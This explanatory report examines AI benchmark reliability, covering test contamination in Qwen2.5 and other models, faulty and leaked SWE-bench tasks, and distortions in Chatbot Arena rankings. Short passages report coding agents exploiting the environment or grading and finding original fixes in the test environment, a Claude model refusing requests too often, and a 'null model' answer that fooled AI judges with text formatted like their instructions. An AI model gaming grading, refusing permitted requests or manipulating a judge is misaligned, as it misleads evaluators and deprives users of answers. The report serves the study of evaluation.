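Outsiders found signs of contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models without seeing the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Another Qwen2.5 model, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the rest of the problem (about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and the correct answer, 7.

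Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed the wording of 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after both models, neither model completed any. Greater mathematical skill in Qwen2.5 is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a model can't use mathematics to work out the exact wording of an unfinished question.

This mattered because many researchers were using Qwen2.5 to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. They had first tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a chat format it hadn't trained on, and it scored much higher without that format, even before any reinforcement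 learning.

They attribute the rest to memorised answers. Their training algorithm limits how much one update should change the probability of a piece of text, in their example to 20% either way. Text with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit (0.4 or 0.6), so the effects of the two limits roughly cancel. Text with a probability of 0.85 can reach its lower limit of 0.68 but not its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely text even likelier. If a model has memorised a test, its likeliest text is often the right answer, so making that text likelier raises the score.

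For an uncontaminated comparison, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random. On these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, while correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Contamination therefore weakens the claims for random rewards, but not the case for reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, and because the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, which they hadn't done on MATH-500.

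### Two accidental leaks

In July 2026 the German team behind the open model Soofi S disclosed that it had trained on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, including the GPQA Diamond subset. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trace the mistake to a label. GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it labels the whole test "train" by default, so the team's software, which selected data by label, included it.

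The team had tracked scores during training and noticed nothing odd. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a smaller gain than the 18 points on HumanEval. Outsiders found the questions in the published data. The team withdrew its GPQA scores and now checks every dataset against a list of approved training portions. It also screens for shared runs of words, though that would probably miss paraphrases like these. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, because the model was improving on other tests at the same time.

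The other case involved Grok 4.5, a model that the programming-tool company Cursor trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on the company's test, CursorBench. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, so it left the score out and said it was updating the test. It has since reported a score for a later model, Grok 4.7, on CursorBench 4.1.

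### What detection can establish

A developer with access to the training data can search it directly for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-exact wording and meaning. Checking those pairs, about five million in all, is manageable, but comparing meanings across a whole pre-training corpus takes far more computation.

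*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical reasoning, used string matching to remove MATH problems from its training data and acknowledged that rephrased versions might remain. It argued that any leak would affect all the methods it compared about equally. That may have been true there, but the argument can fail. In the Qwen2.5 results, training with random rewards appeared to work on a leaked test but not on a clean one.

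Without the training data, researchers have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. Completing a truncated question is strong evidence only if the missing part is hard to guess, and the last few words of a mathematics problem are often predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) is about the false positives and false negatives of such tests. Wu and colleagues' results include likely false positives. When they showed Llama 3.1 8B 80% of each problem in the 2025 AIME, it completed the text of three of the 30, although the exam took place after the model's release.

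Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a less direct sign. They measure how probable a model finds each item in a dataset, then put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, but it tends to disrupt a memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable:

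S = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(x) < 0]

Here N is the number of items, Δ(x) is the change in the average log probability of item x, and the bracket equals 1 if the change is negative and 0 otherwise. In trials on models with known training data, a dataset the model had trained on scored higher than one it hadn't in 99.9% of pairs, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods.

A high score from this method still doesn't prove that the model trained on the test. Zawalski and colleagues note that closely related or synthetic data can also produce a high score. When they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, it also looked contaminated on the others. The method detects familiarity with a kind of material, so it is useful for spotting soft contamination but can't be used to distinguish a leaked test from legitimate practice.

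A test that finds no contamination may be no more conclusive. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluates ten detection methods on models that reason at length before answering. The methods could detect contamination from fine-tuning at first, but later reinforcement learning on clean problems concealed it. When the researchers instead trained an advanced reasoning model on test questions and worked reasoning, the methods found hardly any evidence of contamination.

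Question dates can also help detect contamination, since a model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. Many researchers have taken lower scores on newer questions as a sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) reconsider that interpretation in *Test of Time*. Newer questions may be harder, as with the second ImageNet.

Even a confirmed leak is difficult to correct for. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) observe that deleting the leaked items changes the test, while trying to suppress memorised answers often makes the model worse at questions it hadn't memorised. They propose slightly altering the model's numerical representation of each question to steer it away from memorised answers with little harm to its performance on other questions. But the method uses a less contaminated model as a guide, so someone first has to identify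 one.

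## SWE-bench, a coding test that leaked and misgraded

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software. From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies treated its SWE-bench Verified version as the standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI then found that models remembered some of the answers and that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse, because remembering the original answer can be the only way to pass a task whose tests reject other correct solutions.

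### From a bug report to a test item

SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task starts from a real bug report or request that someone later resolved. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests, which are short programs from the project itself. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else.

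The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The developers added a warning that the setting was obsolete, and their test checks the warning's exact wording, which they had settled on in a discussion that the model can't read.

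To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and filled the rest of the 500 places at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

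The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of programming. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

### A function name nobody mentioned

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

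One of the faulty tasks concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code, and a user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution included a new function called get_annotation. Their test file begins by importing that function by name, but the name isn't in the request. If a model writes a correct solution but calls its function something else, it fails the task because Python can't find get_annotation and stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

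In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details like this. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original developer fixed all three at once.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that none of the top five systems had solved. The true share may be higher than 16%, because OpenAI checked only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Checking failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss tasks that models pass easily because the tests are too weak.

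### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI also checked whether models had trained on the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to them.

All three models had memorized details of some tasks. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the description didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and reproduced a programmer's comment from it word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the description and the exact new rule for valid usernames.

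This is strong evidence that the models had trained on these tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published selected examples rather than the number of tasks each model remembered. A model may also be able to recite a fix only under persistent questioning, and not use it when working on the task.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tried to measure how much models remembered across many tasks. It gave them only the bug report and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside SWE-bench. The difference could come from remembering the tasks or just from knowing famous projects well. A programmer who has worked on Django for years could also guess many of the files.

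### When memory beats a broken test

GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, use a new setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1. That information came from the published notes on a release later than the code in the task, and nobody fixing a bug in current software can draw on notes from a future release.

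Leaks therefore matter most on faulty tasks. A strong model would usually solve a fair task without remembering the fix, but it may pass a task with a hidden requirement only because it remembers the fix.

Suppose two models each solve 80% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI's audit found no fault with. If neither can solve the other 82, both score 67%. If one has memorized enough from its training data to pass half of those 82, it scores 75%, although it is no better at programming than the other model.

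Later scores suggest that something like this happened. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a developer-reported score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Memory probably explains some of those passes. But a strong model may also guess a function's name from a project's conventions, and the engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

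### SWE-Bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. 731 tasks are public, 276 use private code bought from startups, and Scale AI holds back the other 858 to check for overfitting later. Scale AI drew the public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone distributing a modified version to share its code, hoping AI companies would avoid training on them.

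They also tried to prevent the pylint problem by giving models a list of requirements and, where necessary, the function names that the tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra information and 8.4% without it. Some of the extra successes may reflect clearer instructions, but the result shows that a score can mean little when the tests depend on unstated details.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from how people ran the test. The 23.3% was for GPT-5 on a medium setting, limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. On a high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the test's official leaderboard, now normally allows 250 steps with no spending limit.

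In July 2026 OpenAI audited this test too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 tasks to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation OpenAI had made five months earlier.

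Models can still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have weak tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found.

### Errors in both directions

Overly strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and leaks raise them. The net effect depends on how common each fault is and on how good the model is.

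The data company Datacurve tried to measure the grading errors. It took 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the resulting code really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the official tests failed 24% of correct solutions and passed 8.5% of wrong ones. If a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, these rates give

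observed score = 0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t)

A model that solves 10% of the problems would score about 15%, while one that solves 70% would score about 56%. The grading errors cancel out for a model that solves about 26%, so they raise the scores of models weaker than that and lower the scores of stronger ones.

These figures are only a rough guide. Datacurve was promoting a rival test, DeepSWE, and its judge could make mistakes too. The rates also can't apply to every model, because they would make any score above 76% impossible. Stronger models probably fail the strict tests less often, either because they work out the unstated requirements or because they remember them. Some agents also found the original fix in the test environment, which raised their scores. Nobody has measured all of these effects together, so a given model's score could be too high or too low.

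### What the gap between the two tests measures

Models score much lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and many people treat the difference as a measure of contamination. Theory Delta, a website with advice for software teams, says Verified scores are inflated by 47 points or more. Morph calls the gap "the cleanest measure" of how much Verified overstates capability.

But the Pro tasks are also harder. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines. For Pro, they excluded tasks that need fewer than ten lines of changes, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. Pro also includes three programming languages besides Python. Scale Labs itself attributes the drop to greater difficulty and realism. Theory Delta's 47 points match the difference between scores of about 70% on Verified and 23% on Pro, and the Pro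 score came from runs with tight limits on steps and spending.

A simple calculation shows how much difficulty alone could explain. Assume that Pro tasks are harder by the same amount for every model, using the S-shaped curve Φ from the ImageNet comparison. A model that scores V on Verified should then score

Φ(Φ⁻¹(V) − d)

on Pro, where Φ⁻¹ converts a score back into a position on the curve and d is the extra difficulty. The last column of the table uses d = 0.72, chosen to fit these eight models. The scores are the developers' own, as listed by Morph.

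| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap (points) | Pro score expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% | 23.3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 63.2% | 22.0 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 80.6% | 55.4% | 25.2 | 56% |
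| MiniMax M3 | 80.5% | 59.0% | 21.5 | 56% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% | 21.6 | 55% |

The expected scores are all within four points of the real ones, so Claude Fable 5's small gap doesn't suggest that its training data were cleaner. A very strong model loses less when tasks get harder. The results would also look much the same if leaks had raised every model's Verified score by a similar amount, so the fit doesn't rule out contamination. Separating the effects of contamination and difficulty would take new tasks as hard as the old ones, like those Scale AI created for school mathematics with GSM1k.

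Pro isn't a clean baseline, because OpenAI found a few cases of contamination in it too, though they were rarer and milder than in Verified. *AgentSeal*, an audit of whether Pro's public tasks appear in public collections of code, warns that a restrictive licence doesn't stop code from spreading. If both tests have leaked, the gap could understate Verified's contamination.

The tasks built on private code are better evidence of progress. The best score on them rose from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% by September 2026, according to Morph. Looser limits and a different harness may account for some of the increase, and OpenAI's audit didn't cover these tasks. But the code isn't on the public internet, so memorised fixes probably don't account for much of the increase. Models have become much better at this kind of work, even if the public scores don't show exactly how much.

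### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In November 2026, the researcher Jatin Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Anyone publishing a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what steps they took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for that part. The rule would also cover companies' internal tests, such as CursorBench, which outsiders can't check.

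Companies already disclose some of this. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic mentioned in its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks flagged some problems. But readers can't work out from a footnote what the score would be without those problems. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its two audits without listing the faulty tasks. With that list, anyone could recalculate the scores on the sound tasks.

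An audit trail makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. In 2024 OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for every task they examined, and all three reviewers had cleared each of the tasks that later turned out to be faulty. Auditing only failures can also inflate scores, because it removes overly strict tests but leaves weak ones in place, so auditors need to check a sample of passes as well.

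Cost used to be a good argument against auditing so thoroughly, but it is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that checks tasks one by one for hidden requirements and unreliable grading. But OpenAI's agents missed many of the weak tests that its engineers noticed, so audits still need people.

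### The tests that came next

No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified, which the research group Epoch AI now labels "Flawed." Scale AI repaired its own test, SWE-Bench Pro, in September 2026. Morph reports that V2 keeps 642 of the original 731 public tasks, blocks agents' internet access while they work, and grades the results in a fresh environment. Scores on V2 aren't comparable with scores on the original version.

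Other teams write or rework tasks for testing. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, and grades depend partly on whether a project could accept the code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle mistakes in the originals. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Scores for the eight models Cognition compared spanned 28 points, up from 11 on the previous version, so the new test separates them better. Cognition sells its own coding agent, which is a reason to want outside checks.

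Some new tests have much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and the best agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grading instead of doing the work as intended. ProgramBench, released in May 2026, gives an agent a program it can run but not read, and the agent must write new code that behaves the same way. Within months, Vetto released a revised version, *ProgramBench Vetted*, with 50 tasks and more checks for unfair or exploitable grading.

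Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which makes leaks much less likely. It has only ten tasks, which involve jobs such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. Running each task many times makes the score on those ten more precise, but it can't show how the model would do on other tasks.

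## Chatbot Arena, where style and selection can raise a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put any question they like to two AI models and vote for the better answer. It has no answer key, unlike the coding tests, which went wrong because their answers had leaked or their grading was faulty. The questions keep changing, so a model can't simply memorise a fixed test, and voters can reward clarity or tact, which exact-match scoring ignores. But voters sometimes prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

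### From votes to ratings

The research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the result.

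Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports players. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. With a 20-point lead, A should win only 53%. The method can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

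That inference works only if the contest stays the same. In an example from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. We can guess that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but we know nothing about Tom's tennis. On the Arena, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left early has a rating based on a different mix of questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing in battles entirely or almost entirely, though the site listed only 47 as retired.

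The votes are not arbitrary, however. The site's founders reported in their paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

### Llama 4 in second place and in 32nd

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had an Arena rating of 1417. That put it second on the leaderboard. The downloadable Maverick was a different version.

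Three days later the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which the Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

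The gap of thirty places could reflect only a modest difference in votes, because many models had nearly the same rating. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models when it came out, on an index that combines many benchmarks, which is a good result but below second place.

Some people accused Meta of training on test questions, which its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied. The Arena result can be explained without such training. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Willison, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. Since both were versions of the same model, the tuning probably accounts for most of the gap between them. It may have made the answers more helpful as well as more appealing,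 but readers can't tell, because Meta's announcement gives the experimental version's Arena rating but not its results on other tests.

### The best of 27

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested many versions on the Arena under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues tracked unnamed models on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 from Meta and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the Arena. A developer could test all its variants and then publish the best one's score.

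As with the ImageNet models, keeping the best of many versions partly selects for luck, so this raises a score even if every variant is equally good. If the limited number of votes gives each rating a standard error σ, the best of n equal variants will on average appear too good by

σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A standard error of 10 points is roughly what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. With 27 variants, the winner would then seem about 20 points better than it is.

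Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise gives an advantage to anyone who can choose the best of several scores.

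LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. As LMArena noted, both figures depend on how widely the simulated variants were assumed to differ. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar result, about 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Luck alone therefore adds perhaps 10 or 20 points.

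Real variants do differ, which increases the total gain but reduces the part due to luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the best will appear about 45 points above the average, of which 36 are a real advantage with voters and nine are luck. The Arena's operators see that advantage as a benefit of testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they argued that if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable defence of the Arena as a measure of what voters like, but a weak defence of the ranking as a measure of intelligence, since the variant voters like best need not be the most capable.

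The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no academic laboratory testing privately. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. But a rule that applies to everyone still helps large companies most if only they have dozens of variants to test.

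The Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the score until it can test the model again, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before release has also carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes. For example, if 1,200 votes overstate a rating by 20 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the error to about 7.5 points. Singh and colleagues had called for the Arena to publish every score, but developers may still test several variants and keep the results private.

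### Practice on the Arena's own questions

A developer that runs its own model for the Arena can also collect the prompts that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena called the figure for open models far too low and put their share at 40.9%. Much of the difference comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted models with fully public code and data separately, at 8.9%. The two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

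Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a fairly small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

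| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score didn't improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. ArenaHard's rankings of ordinary models have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that match may not hold for a model trained specially on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many rating points it would add.

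This is more like training on the test task than contamination, and the skill may be useful to people who ask similar questions. But Arena visitors don't ask about every subject. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### Taking out length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked among the best models on the Arena, above several larger ones. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, examined its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused requests a little too often. It seems fair for a model to lose votes over needless refusals, since they leave the visitor without an answer. But when bullet points win votes, that is a presentation effect, a change in judgement caused by how an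 answer looks rather than whether it is correct.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to separate the two, called style control. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

P is the chance that A wins, and β_A and β_B are the models' strengths. The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences on votes. The differences are relative, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, the extra wins raise the estimated effect of length instead of the estimated strengths of the models that write long answers.

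Length had by far the largest effect, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. Assuming LMSYS scaled each difference to a standard deviation of 1, as statisticians usually do, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of votes, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
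|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell, and Claude 3 Opus rose six places. The top model kept its position, so its rank wasn't due to style alone.

The adjusted ranking can also be wrong, because long answers are sometimes better. When a model shows its working on a mathematics problem, the answer is longer and more likely to be right. Style control may then attribute votes to length when the model earned them by reasoning well. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials, which could test the effect of length more directly.

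Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version, so length and formatting probably explain only part of what Meta's tuning achieved. Tone may explain some of the rest. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers did surprisingly well against neutral ones, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own. When the researchers also adjusted the ratings for tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

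VibeCheck, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, searches for such traits without a fixed list. A language model reads pairs of answers and suggests how two models differ, then a panel of models scores the answers on each trait. In Arena conversations that compared Llama 3 70B with models such as GPT-4, Llama was rated friendlier and funnier. The traits identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Manner influences votes, but most individual votes remain hard to predict from it. Like style control, VibeCheck finds associations, so a trait that predicts votes may not cause them.

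The preference for long, formatted answers extends beyond Chatbot Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found strong preferences for both length and formatting on the company's own voting platform.

### When the judge is a model

Human votes take time to collect, so several tests, including ArenaHard, use a language model as the judge. Such judges can be much easier to fool than people. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, scored 83.0 on the automatic version of ArenaHard and got 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which were among the best results on all three. The answer contained text formatted to look like part of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. The AlpacaEval win rate was already corrected for answer length,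 but this did not prevent the trick from working.

This was a deliberate attack on the judges of 2024, and no human voter would have been fooled by it. It shows that a judge can agree closely with people on ordinary models and still fail badly when someone sets out to exploit it. It doesn't show that those judges were usually wrong about honest answers. A judge that agrees closely with voters may also have the same bias toward long answers.

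By 2026, AI judges were a routine part of testing, often used for narrower questions than which of two answers is better. Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, used one in their search for duplicated test items. The Arena uses a language model to filter out conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. In October 2026, it also began using a model to decide whether an AI agent had made a mistake when typing commands into a computer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the simple rules it had used before sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. A judge that checks for a specific event is less likely to be swayed by style, but it can still be wrong.

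### What the votes measure

The Arena is still one of the best-known AI rankings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* says it is widely cited as a measure of quality. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes. The site now discards votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns and limits how often the same prompt can count. It also shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's position to indicate how uncertain the order is. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default for text in late October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

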